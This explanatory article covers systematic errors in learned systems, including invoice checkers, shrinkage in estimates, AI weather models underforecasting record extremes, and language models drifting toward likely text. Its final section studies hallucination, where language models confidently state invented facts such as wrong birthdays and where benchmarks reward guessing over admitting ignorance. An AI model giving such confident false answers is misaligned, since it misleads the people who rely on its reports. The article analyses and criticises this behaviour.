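# Systematic errors of learned systems under normal operating conditions, and how reliability metrics should report them

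## What a systematic error under normal conditions is

A systematic error recurs in the same direction or on the same kind of input, so anyone who knows the pattern can predict it. Learned systems, whose behaviour developers fit to data or feedback instead of writing out as rules, make such errors in normal operation, without an attack or a change in the data they receive. An accuracy figure shows how many errors a system makes but not their pattern, which often determines what a user can do about them.

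Two hypothetical systems each check 100 invoices a day and mark every one "pay" or "hold". Both are 90% accurate. Ten invoices a day are handwritten, and the first system gets all of those wrong and every printed one right. The second has a one-in-ten chance of getting any invoice wrong, so it makes about ten errors a day with no pattern to which invoices are affected. If someone reruns an invoice it got wrong, it will probably mark it correctly.

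A user of the first system can give the handwritten invoices to a clerk and rely on the machine for the rest. The second system's mistakes could be on any invoice, so a clerk who rereads ten at random will find one mistake on average and would have to reread every invoice to find them all. Running the second system three times on each invoice and taking the majority verdict reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8% (the chance that at least two of three independent runs fail, or 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). Repetition doesn't help with the first system, because it returns the same wrong answer each time.

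This assumes that the user knows about the handwriting and can spot it before any payment is made. For a user who doesn't know, the first system is probably worse, because the same few suppliers suffer every time.

### The basic terms

Normal operating conditions are the kinds of input and use that a system was trained and approved for, without attack or shift in the data. For the invoice checker, that means scans of supplier invoices from the company's own mailroom.

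Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, 90 out of 100 in the example. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. If the checker gives 200 verdicts marked "80% sure" and 160 are right, it is calibrated at that level. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one, and guessing gives 0.5. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.5, the right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

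A system can be well calibrated and still have a poor AUROC. Suppose the first invoice system attaches 90% confidence to every answer. It is right 90% of the time, so its calibration is perfect overall. But its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same confidence, so the scores can't reveal that handwriting is the problem.

Bias is the part of the error that remains in a system's average or most common answer, and variance is the part due to scatter around that answer. A kitchen scale that shows 102, 103 and 104 grams for a 100-gram weight has a bias of 3 grams and a variance of about 0.67. When errors are measured as squared distances, the average error equals the bias squared plus the variance, which here is 9 + 0.67 = 9.67.

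### Random and systematic error in measurement and safety engineering

Measurement science distinguishes systematic from random error by considering repeated measurements. The JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the component that "in replicate measurements remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". Random error is the component that varies unpredictably, and the JCGM defines it relative to the average of an infinite number of repeated measurements. The random error of a single reading is its distance from that average, and the systematic error is the distance from the average to the true value. Someone who knows the size of a systematic error can correct for it even without knowing its cause. In the invoice case, the correction is simply to reverse the first system's verdict whenever the invoice is handwritten.

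Safety engineers instead classify failures by cause. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a working group in the aircraft, rail and car industries, quotes the definitions in ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. Random hardware failures occur unpredictably over a part's life and follow a probability distribution. A systematic failure has a deterministic link to a particular cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or a similar factor can eliminate it. For software, ISO 26262 covers only systematic failures.

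A systematic failure can look random to an observer. *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* (Schäbe, 2025) gives the hardware example of a device that cannot withstand a temperature listed in its own specification. The flaw is present from the start, but the device fails only when the weather reaches that temperature, which happens at a random time. Safety standards assign no probability to such failures because, according to Schäbe, nobody knows how to. They instead prescribe quality management, design principles and testing to make systematic failures rare enough to neglect compared with random ones.

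Learned systems don't fit this scheme well. Their mistakes come from design and data, like software bugs, but developers report them as a rate, like relay failures. Delseny and colleagues argue that machine-learning components have both kinds of error, and that current software standards therefore do not apply to them. The car industry has since added further categories. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards that arise from a vehicle's intended function even when the system is free of the faults that ISO 26262 addresses. ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), a specification for AI in road vehicles, lists "output insufficiencies" of AI elements next to systematic errors and random hardware errors. A worked example on traffic signs from BSI, the British standards body, uses the same division.

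Terminology differs between fields, which can confuse readers. A network that misreads the same type of sign every morning has an "insufficiency" under the car standards and a "systematic error" in measurement terms. The measurement sense is the useful one for predicting the next mistake.

### Why a percentage looks like a dice roll

ARP4761, aviation's guideline for safety assessment, defines reliability as the probability that an item does its required job without failure for a stated period under specified conditions. This definition works well for parts that wear out. Delseny and colleagues show how to convert a model's accuracy into a similar figure. A pedestrian detector that errs on one obstacle in 1,000 fails 0.06 times an hour in a city where an obstacle appears every minute, and 0.001 times an hour in the countryside, where one appears every hour. These rates are valid as averages,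 but it doesn't follow from them that every pedestrian faces the same, independent 1-in-1,000 chance of an error.

*Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building software around machine-learned models, contrasts a model's errors with the failure of steel axles on a train. Whether one axle breaks is largely independent of whether another does, so engineers can multiply probabilities and add spares. A model fails on particular inputs. The chapter's example is an obstacle detector that is 99.99% accurate but consistently misses wheelchair users. If a second detector is a copy of the first, both miss every wheelchair user. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same person only once in 100 million cases. Separate models also tend to make similar mistakes when they learn from the same data, according to the chapter.

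(The example belongs to normal operating conditions only if the training data included wheelchair users. A detector that never saw one is facing an unfamiliar kind of input, which is a different problem. So is an attack, such as a sticker on the platform that someone designed to pass for an obstacle.)

Part of the confusion comes from training, which does involve chance. A model retrained on a slightly different sample will make somewhat different mistakes. Machine-learning textbooks usually call this sensitivity "variance". But a company ships one model, and most trained models always return the same output for the same input. Even if a blind spot arose by chance during training, it stays in the shipped model, so an error the developer counts as variance is systematic for the customer. Language models often choose their answers partly at random, which adds variation on every run. Researchers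 can separate this variation from the stable error by asking the same question many times.

An error count has the same limit when used to compare a machine with a person. In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) imagine an oncologist, right in 950 of 1,000 past judgments, who thinks a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. A medical AI that was right in 990 of 1,000 gives the opposite verdict. The machine's verdict is better supported if we consider only these numbers. Rathkopf and Heinrichs resist that conclusion because the record counts failures without describing them. If the machine's ten failures were all patients with the same rare blood disorder, and this patient has it, the machine's record gives no reason to trust its verdict here, though the oncologist's record may still be a good reason to trust theirs.

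### Wrong by what standard?

Whether a consistent response is an error depends on what it is compared with. Suppose the company's clerks used to hold every invoice from one small supplier because of a quarrel, since settled, and developers trained the checker on the clerks' old decisions. The checker now holds that supplier's invoices too. The invoices are valid, so the checker is wrong every time when compared with the truth, though it matches its training target every time. Whether it serves the user's purpose depends on the user. A firm that wants its bills paid promptly has a problem, but a firm that would rather delay a hundred good invoices than pay one bad one may not mind. Metrologists also allow some choice of reference. The JCGM vocabulary accepts a true value, the value of a very precise measurement standard, or a conventional value.

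We cannot identify a system's errors simply by looking up what its internal states mean and checking whether they are true. Philosophers of mind have tried to do this for brains, but their approach has difficulty accounting for errors that happen every time under normal conditions.

Tracking theories hold that a mental state is about whatever it correlates with, or whatever causes it. In the crudest version, mistakes are impossible. If a cow seen through the window at night sets off the same state as a horse, then the state means "horse, or cow at night", and it is true on both occasions. Defenders of the approach therefore say that a state's content comes from what it tracks in certain favoured conditions, such as those in which the state helped the animal's ancestors to survive. The cow at night can then be a mistake, because it lies outside those conditions. But no mistake can occur inside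 them, because whatever the state tracks there is, by definition, what it means. If an animal makes the same apparent error every time in those conditions, it counts as correct.

Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, objects that tracking theories leave no room for reliable misrepresentation, or "getting things wrong in the same way all the time". The model is a test that is reliable without being valid. The SAT, the American college entrance exam, gives the same student much the same score twice. If its critics are right that it predicts college success badly, then it consistently measures something else, perhaps hours of preparation or parents' income. Perception could be similar. Suppose nothing in the world has a colour. Experiences of red would then always be false, but they would still be useful, since a driver could find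 a red car in a parking lot by scanning for red. Tracking theories rely on that kind of usefulness to fix content, so they have to count the experience as true. Mendelovici's argument doesn't require colours to be unreal. The objection is that a theory of meaning should leave the question open, whereas tracking theories let a person establish that redness exists by noticing that they see red and that seeing red is useful, without examining any object that looks red.

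*Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics* (Artiga, 2013) defends teleosemantics, the best-known tracking theory, on which a state represents whatever explains why evolution selected the mechanism that produces it. Cockroaches have fine hairs that respond to fast-moving air, and they run when the hairs respond, though usually there is no predator. Artiga argues that the state still represents a predator, because the occasions when there was one explain why the mechanism survived. The theory therefore allows most of the state's activations to be false. The Ebbinghaus illusion, where a circle looks smaller among large circles than an identical one does among small circles, is likewise a regular by-product of a way of perceiving size that is mostly accurate. Teleosemantics excludes only the case where a state represents one property although a different property explains all of its evolutionary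 success. Artiga doesn't count this as an objection, because excluding that case just restates the theory.

Mendelovici's (2016) reply, *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, tightens the definition so that every application of the state must be false, which excludes the cockroach example. Mendelovici also argues that a consequence doesn't become acceptable because it follows quickly from the theory. Someone who holds that people imagine a thing if and only if it is true could also say that the absurd results merely restate the view. Heaviness is a less exotic candidate than colour. People perceive it as belonging to the object and are apt to infer that a rock which is hard to lift on Earth will be hard to lift on the Moon, although the feeling tracks a relation between the rock and the planet. Whether this account of heaviness is right is an empirical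 question, and Mendelovici thinks a theory of content shouldn't settle it in advance.

Most errors of learned systems resemble the cases that neither side regards as a threat to teleosemantics. An X-ray classifier that goes wrong on images from one scanner is like the Ebbinghaus illusion, and an alarm that developers set to go off too easily is like the cockroach. The contested case also has an important counterpart in systems that developers trained on a stand-in for what they cared about. If arrest records shaped a crime-risk score, then a theory that bases meaning on what shaped a system implies that the score is about arrests and can hardly be wrong about crime. Mendelovici's objection has force there, because the buyer wanted to know about crime.

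Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, comes closer to giving a test, using an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. In the example, a creature represents a predator 30 feet away as being 20 feet away, runs faster because of it, and survives more often. If the state only ever leads to running, then on Shea's account it means "30 feet" and there is no mistake. If the same state also guided a stone throw, and the stone went 20 feet, this second use would give the state a different content, and the state could be wrong about the distance. Shea doubts that such conflicts arise in the simple unconscious systems the book mainly covers.

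Shea allows for systematic error when missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm. Evolution or learning can tune a system to signal danger on weak evidence, and the system will then often misrepresent the world while operating just as its history shaped it to. On this account, misrepresentation and malfunction can each occur without the other. ISO 21448 rests on a similar idea, since it covers hazardous behaviour by systems in which nothing has broken.

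The problem of the night-time cow also arises when researchers try to read a neural network's internal states. They often look for a pattern of activity that appears when, and only when, a picture contains a horse. But if the network confuses night-time cows with horses, its real horse pattern will appear for those cows too, and correlation alone cannot distinguish a horse detector that errs from a horse-or-night-cow detector that works. One remedy, borrowed from teleosemantics, is to ask what training shaped the pattern to do. But training adjusts the network to improve its final output, and a single part may have no job of its own. Another remedy is to look at what the network does next. If it sharpens a dark, blurry picture of the cow into a clear picture of a horse, it has made an internal error. If its outputs split evenly between a plain brown coat and black-and-white patches, the pattern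 may just mean "horse or night-time cow". In the Moon rock and stone throw examples, too, the error becomes visible when the state is used for something else.

To judge its supplier, the invoice company still has to decide what the checker is for and which answers count as correct.

### Errors that a different design would remove

Some systematic errors would remain after any redesign. Suppose one invoice in ten arrives with its order number torn off, 70% of those torn invoices are valid, and nothing else on the page separates the valid ones from the rest. A system that has to answer does best by marking them all "pay", which is wrong for 30% of them, or 3% of all invoices. These errors are systematic because they always occur on the same kind of invoice and in the same direction. Marking a random 70% of the torn invoices "pay" would make the errors harder to predict but raise the error rate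 on those invoices to 42%.

Statisticians call the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach the Bayes risk. A system's excess risk is its average loss above that minimum, which Delseny and colleagues trace to several sources. Approximation error occurs when even the best model in the chosen family fits the truth imperfectly. Estimation error comes from learning from a finite sample, and optimisation error from training that fails to find the best model available. A different choice of model, more data or better training can reduce these errors. If a checker gets 10% of invoices wrong and the Bayes risk is 3%, the other seven percentage points could in principle be removed.

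The error floor depends on what evidence the system has and whether it must answer every case. If the checker can look up the missing order number in the purchasing database, the 3% may disappear. If it can pass torn invoices to a clerk, who telephones the supplier, the machine's share of the error falls to zero, but the clerk has to make ten calls a day. The floor also depends on how mistakes are weighted, because different weights change the best achievable behaviour. Delseny and colleagues point out that the usual training losses treat a missed pedestrian and a falsely detected one alike, although the first can cause an injury and the second only a needless hard stop.

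In practice nobody can compute the Bayes risk, because that would take exact knowledge of how inputs and right answers occur together in the world. General learning theorems don't help much either. Delseny and colleagues work through one that limits how far a model's error in use can exceed its error in training. For a model of the complexity they take as typical of deep learning, the theorem requires around 10¹⁵ training examples to limit that gap to about one in 100,000, though tighter results exist for some cases.

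People can tell that an error is removable when someone else avoids it using the same evidence. If a clerk reads the handwritten invoices correctly from the same scans, the first system's errors on them are removable, even if its developers say handwriting is difficult. Errors on the torn invoices are harder to classify. If the clerk and every rival system fail on them too, the evidence may be missing, or they may all be overlooking the same clue.

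## Errors towards the typical case

The checker that marks every torn invoice "pay" errs towards the more common answer because most torn invoices are valid. Systems that predict a quantity have a similar tendency, which statisticians call shrinkage. When the evidence about a case is noisy, the prediction with the smallest average error lies between the value the evidence suggests and the usual value, so unusual cases look more ordinary than they are.

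### Shrinking one reading

Suppose a system estimates patients' blood pressure from a single cuff reading. True pressures have a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 10. The cuff adds noise with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. The true pressures and the noise both follow a bell curve, and the noise does not depend on the true pressure.

The system multiplies the reading's deviation from 120 by some number k. If k is 1, it reports the reading unchanged, and if k is 0, it reports 120 for everyone. For a patient whose true deviation is d and whose reading contains noise e, the estimated deviation is k(d + e), so the error is

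k(d + e) − d = ke − (1 − k)d.

Squaring this and averaging over all patients (the cross term averages to zero) gives

mean squared error = k² × (variance of noise) + (1 − k)² × (variance of true values).

Raising k lets in more noise, while lowering it flattens more of the real differences between patients. The derivative with respect to k is zero at

k = (variance of true values) / (variance of true values + variance of noise).

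Here k = 100/200 = 0.5. The mean squared error is 25 + 25 = 50, compared with 100 for the raw readings. But a patient whose true pressure is 140, which is 20 above the mean, gets an estimate of 130 on average.

Patients near the mean get most of the benefit. For a patient at the mean of 120, the mean squared error falls from 100 to 25. For the patient at 140, it rises to 125, of which 100 is squared bias and 25 is variance. The raw reading has a lower mean squared error for the roughly 8% of patients who are more than about 17 points from the mean.

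### Why a calibration check misses it

A calibration check for a system that predicts quantities groups cases by their prediction and compares each group's average outcome with that prediction. This system passes the check. For example, the patients with an estimate of 130 all had a reading of 140. A few of them have a true pressure of 140 or more, but most have a lower pressure and a reading that was too high, because many more patients have pressures near the mean. The group's true pressures average 130, which matches the estimate.

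The error appears when we group patients by their true pressure instead:

| | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true pressure of patients with this estimate | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 |
| Average estimate for patients with this true pressure | 110 | 115 | 120 | 125 | 130 |

Out of 10,000 patients, about 228 have a true pressure above 140, but the system estimates a pressure above 140 for only about 23, including any whose true pressure is lower.

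Knowing the direction of a systematic error usually makes it possible to correct it, as with the handwritten invoices. That doesn't work here. Adding 10 to every estimate of 130 would help the patients who are really at 140, but it would make the group as a whole worse, since its average is already right. A correction needs some other information about the patient. If the patient comes from a clinic for high blood pressure, for instance, the system should pull the reading towards that clinic's average and not towards 120. (A system that pulls everyone towards the majority's average can also do harm to a minority group whose average differs.)

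### Weather forecasts of extremes

GraphCast (Google DeepMind), Pangu-Weather (Huawei) and FuXi (Fudan University) are neural networks that forecast the weather. They were trained on about four decades of past weather to minimize the average squared or absolute error. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, today's measurements are compatible with many states of the weather next week, and the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of those states.

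If a storm of strength 1 is equally likely to hit either of two towns, a forecast of a half-strength storm in both has a total squared error of 0.5 wherever it hits. A forecast of a full-strength storm in one town has an error of 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong, or 1 on average. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because a misplaced storm counts as an error both where it was forecast and where it struck. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) derives the general rule that if a forecast has a correlation of ρ with the truth, its squared error is lowest when its standard deviation is ρ times that of the truth. In the cuff example, ρ is 0.71, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 7.1, compared with 10 for the true pressures.

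In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of AI weather models on extremes. They used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from the European weather centre ECMWF, to find the hottest, coldest and windiest values for each place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. They then collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke one of these records. On land in 2020, there were 162,751 such cases for heat, 53,345 for wind and 32,991 for cold, although one heatwave can account for many of them because neighbouring places count separately. They compared the AI models with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, which solves physical equations.

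Most of the learned models had smaller errors than HRES across all 2020 weather, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking events at nearly all lead times. The learned models forecast too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the record. Zhang and colleagues infer that the models have a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data and a structural problem with extrapolation.

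But shrinkage also produces an error, (1 − k)d in the cuff example, that grows in proportion to how unusual the case is, with no upper limit. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Beyond the record*. Even an ideal forecast of the average falls short, on average, of outcomes selected for being extreme. With the same forecast information, raising the threshold for "extreme" never reduces the shortfall.

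HRES avoids this because it is a single run of the physics, so it shows one possible future rather than an average. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of 50 runs from slightly different starting points. On heat records in 2022, HRES was above the ensemble average in more than 80% of cases and had a much lower error. The ensemble also uses physics, so a cap learned from training data can't explain why its average is too cool. HRES also has finer resolution, however, which may explain some of the difference.

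The ranking of models can also depend on the reference data. Van Velthoven and colleagues revisited the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid. For heat records forecast two days ahead, GraphCast's root-mean-square error was 1.42°C and HRES's was 2.27°C when ERA5 served as the truth. When HRES's own starting analysis served as the truth, the same forecasts of the same events had errors of 1.40°C for GraphCast and 0.87°C for HRES, which reversed the ranking. HRES did better on wind records with either reference. The temperature result therefore seems sensitive to the choice of reference, and the wind result much less so.

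### The objective or the data?

Extremes are also rare, so a model has few examples to learn from, which could make its forecasts too moderate whatever its training objective. The most direct way to separate the two causes is to change the objective and keep the data the same. Subich and colleagues did this by briefly retraining GraphCast on data it had already learned from, using a modified squared error that no longer favours smooth forecasts. The original model made tropical cyclones too weak, increasingly so at longer lead times. In the summer of 2022, the retrained model's cyclones were about as strong as those in its training data, and it located them as accurately as the original did. Cyclones in the training data are themselves weaker than those observed, which a new objective can't fix.

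Two other findings also suggest that rarity is not the whole explanation. FuXi uses three networks, one each for days 0–5, 5–10 and 10–15. Decancq, Mortier and colleagues (2026), in *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability*, found that its forecasts become abruptly smoother between day 10 and day 11, when the long-range network takes over, although extremes are no rarer in the historical record for day 11 than for day 10. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* reports that GraphCast underestimated all five of the heaviest 12-hour rainfalls in the 2020–2023 test data, which peaked at around 90 to 100 mm. It forecast a peak near 60 mm for one of them, a storm in Florida, although its training data included a similar kind of storm with 126 mm.

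Rarity also has an effect of its own. *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning* (2025) gives a mathematical condition under which common estimators, including those that minimise squared error, fail on extremes that are missing from their data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies, describes an experiment in which researchers removed strong tropical cyclones from the training data of another model, FourCastNet. The model then forecast Category 5 storms, the strongest class, poorly. Zhang and colleagues also found that the gap between HRES and the learned models was widest at short lead times, when the possible futures have hardly diverged and averaging should have the least effect. This is some evidence that the rarity of extremes in the training data contributes to the errors, although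 the choice of reference may explain part of the gap.

None of these studies quantifies each cause's share of the error. For the kinds of storms and rain found in the training data, the training objective probably accounts for most of the muting that the model adds. For events beyond anything in the data, which are at the edge of normal operating conditions, the shares are unclear. As Messori and colleagues point out, almost all tests on record-breaking weather used models trained on squared error, so both causes were present.

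More broadly, learned models in the review are mostly better than physics-based ones at forecasting the tracks of tropical cyclones and mostly worse at forecasting their intensity, which is consistent with shrinkage. The winds that steer a cyclone span thousands of kilometres and are fairly predictable. Its intensity depends on smaller features that are harder to predict, so a squared-error forecast flattens them more.

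### Likely and unlikely sentences

Language models are subject to a similar pull. Developers first train them to predict the next word in a huge body of text, which biases them towards common strings of words over rare ones. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that this would cause errors even in tasks where how common the answer is should not matter.

The main example in "Embers of Autoregression" is rot-13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. The likely answers were 100 sentences from a news site. Less likely ones were made by replacing some words with improbable words of the same length, and the least likely also had their word order shuffled. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, decoded 51% of the likely sentences correctly and 13% of the unlikely ones. When the answer was "Sorry, Annathon writes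 to our Copyright Users", it gave "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users".

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an answer given the input is proportional to

P(input | answer) × P(answer).

Suppose a model's imperfect decoding favours "Annathon" over "Annabeth" by 20 to 1, but "Annabeth" is 100 times as common in text. The combined odds are then 5 to 1 for "Annabeth". If the model decoded perfectly, P(input | Annabeth) would be zero and the frequency of the name wouldn't matter. (If it has almost no evidence about the answer, the same pull can lead it to invent a plausible fact.)

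The experiments rule out some other explanations. GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly, so an inability to identify letters doesn't explain the errors. Random sampling doesn't either, because the researchers set the model to choose the most probable word at each step. The effect also appeared outside ciphers. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence, and 53% of the time when it wasn't.

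Unlike the error in the blood pressure example, this one is entirely avoidable in principle, because the coded text determines the answer. More computation per question reduced it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests with o1, a model OpenAI trained to work through problems step by step before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to generate more intermediate text when the answer was unlikely. On some tasks it was almost perfect on both common and rare variants, but the gap could return when the tasks were made harder. For example, when every word in the lists to be sorted began with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

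These results are old, and the percentages are a poor guide to the models of 2026. Given the argument from Bayes' rule, any remaining effect is likely to appear on tasks hard enough that the model still makes mistakes, and in the amount of work it does on tasks it gets right. A model that can run a short program to decode the cipher doesn't need to guess, and McCoy and colleagues suggest this kind of remedy.

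### What reduces the pull, and what it costs

Better evidence reduces both the average error and the pull towards the typical case. If a nurse averages four independent cuff readings, the variance of the noise falls from 100 to 25 and k rises to 0.8. The mean squared error drops to 20, and the patient whose true pressure is 140 gets an average estimate of 136. This takes four times as many readings, and some pull remains as long as there is any noise.

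Weather forecasters have tried the same remedy with more informative data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces WeatherNext Cyclones, a global model trained on a cyclone database as well as general atmospheric data. It forecasts cyclone intensity better than specialised regional models such as HAFS, despite using much coarser input. It also produces a range of possible forecasts rather than a single average, so the database may not be the only reason for its better performance.

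Changing the objective can restore the missing extremes without new evidence, but it raises the average error. In the cuff example, setting k to 0.71 gives the estimates the same spread as the true pressures. The mean squared error rises from 50 to about 59, and patients with a true pressure of 140 still get an average estimate of only 134. Removing the pull completely restores the raw readings, which have a mean squared error of 100. About 786 of 10,000 patients would then have a reading above 140, though only 228 have a true pressure that high. Subich and colleagues' retraining of GraphCast took little computation, about 26 days of work for one graphics processor, but at long lead times the new model produced more fine detail than the real atmosphere has.

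The alternative is to report probabilities. For a patient with a reading of 140, the system can give a best estimate of 130 and an 8% chance that the true pressure is above 140. The sum of these probabilities over all 10,000 patients is 228, which is the correct number of patients with a true pressure above 140, but the probabilities don't reveal which patients those are.

Newer weather models produce dozens of possible forecasts. Wessel and colleagues tested two of them, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on heat in 2022. Both gave heat records about the right total probability, while records occurred 48% more often than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble predicted. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every run in the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. Results were mixed when ERA5 was the reference. The learned models again did better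 against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but half of the station records were still hotter than all of their forecasts. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found that two such models in operational use outperformed the physics ensemble by a wider margin near tropical cyclones than globally.

A better score for extremes doesn't always mean better forecasts of the extremes that happen. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 beat the physics ensemble by 21% on a score for heat records two days ahead, but about 99% of that gain came from cases where no record occurred and the model had given one a lower probability. Scoring only the cases where a record occurred would also mislead, because it favours forecasts that exaggerate. For example, if a blood pressure system added 10 to every estimate, it would be right on average for patients at 140, but its mean squared error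 over all patients would triple to 150.

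## Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A language model with no evidence about a fact can still produce a normal-looking answer. In May 2025, researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Confident, plausible falsehoods like these are usually called hallucinations.

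Anyone who knows that the training text rarely mentions a person's birthday can predict that the model will name a wrong date instead of declining to answer. The date changed from run to run, so each answer looks like a random error, unlike other wrong answers that are the same every time.

The example comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint written mostly at OpenAI. It argues that training on text makes a model invent facts even if the text contains no errors, and that the usual tests then favour models that keep guessing. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

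### From judging text to writing it

A base model is a language model that has had only the first stage of training, next-word prediction. Kalai and colleagues compare producing valid text with the simpler task of judging whether a given text is valid. They prove that a base model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in judging.

The proof uses these quantities:

- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
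- p is the distribution of the training text, which contains no errors. p̂(x) is the probability that the model produces the text x.
- err is the model's error rate in writing, the total probability it gives to texts in E.
- err_iiv ("is it valid") is its error rate in judging. Half of the test texts come from p, and half are errors picked at random from E. The model counts as accepting a text if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|.
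- δ is the gap between how often the model produces the texts it accepts and how often those same texts occur under p.

The theorem is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The judge can err by accepting false texts or by rejecting valid ones. The model produces each accepted false text with a probability above 1/|E|. The same text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The model gives each rejected valid text a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together these texts get at most |V|/|E|. But the model produces rejected texts as often as they occur in the training distribution, to within δ, so the rest of their probability has to fall on false texts.

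When a person's birthday is missing from the training text, a model with no information about it gives each of the 365 possible dates, one true and 364 false, a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects all of them. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. The judge accepts nothing, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

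Training tends to make δ small. The standard training objective penalises a model for giving low probability to text that occurs. If the model produced its accepted texts too often or too rarely overall, multiplying all their probabilities by one factor would reduce the penalty, and δ is the slope of the penalty as that factor changes. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it avoids the bound because its output no longer resembles its training text. If that text always states a date, the model's δ is 1.

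Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration, and conclude that a model that doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated. They mean calibration to the training text, which differs from agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. A model that declines to name a date can still report correctly that its best guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. So the theorem doesn't rule out a model that both answers truthfully and states its confidence honestly.

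### Facts that appear once

The share of facts that occur only once in a text helps estimate how much the text leaves out. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. A mention removed at random has a 20% chance of being the only one for that person, so the next mention added has about a 20% chance of concerning somebody the collection doesn't cover. This method goes back to Alan Turing.

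When a person's birthday is missing from the training data, a base model still states a date as readily as the training text would, and that date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. With 20% of birthdays missing, the model's expected error rate on birthdays is 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

Kalai and colleagues prove a formal version for facts that are random and unrelated to each other. With a probability of at least 99%,

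err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

N is the number of training examples, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N. min|E_c| and max|E_c| are the smallest and largest numbers of wrong answers that any question has, both 364 for birthdays. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" also proves that some model with δ = 0 has an error rate of at most sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N. With sr at 20% and a billion examples, the bounds put the lowest error rate for such a model between 18.9% and 20.0%. With a million examples, the lower bound is only 7.7%, so the bounds establish an error rate close to sr only for large training sets.

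The rule uses the facts a model has seen once to estimate how many facts it has not seen. It does not mean that models get the facts they saw once wrong. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* uses a model that remembers every fact it has seen, even once, and guesses only about the others.

The bound also leaves some hallucinations unexplained. Most country capitals appear many times in training text, so sr is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. But references to books and articles also tend to appear in several places, and models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A different design could remove such errors, and also errors in counting letters. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which spells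 the word out before answering, correctly counted one.

### Why guessing survives further training

Further training, often on human feedback, can teach a base model to decline to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because of how the field grades models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". An answer with probability c of being right therefore earns c points on average, so guessing scores better than declining whenever c is above zero. On 3,650 questions about birthdays the model doesn't know, always guessing earns about 10 points and produces about 3,640 false answers, while always declining earns no points.

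"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses from 1 to 10. The suggested score is 5 or 6 for a fair response with some factual errors and 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user, so an admission of ignorance may score lower than a partly invented answer.

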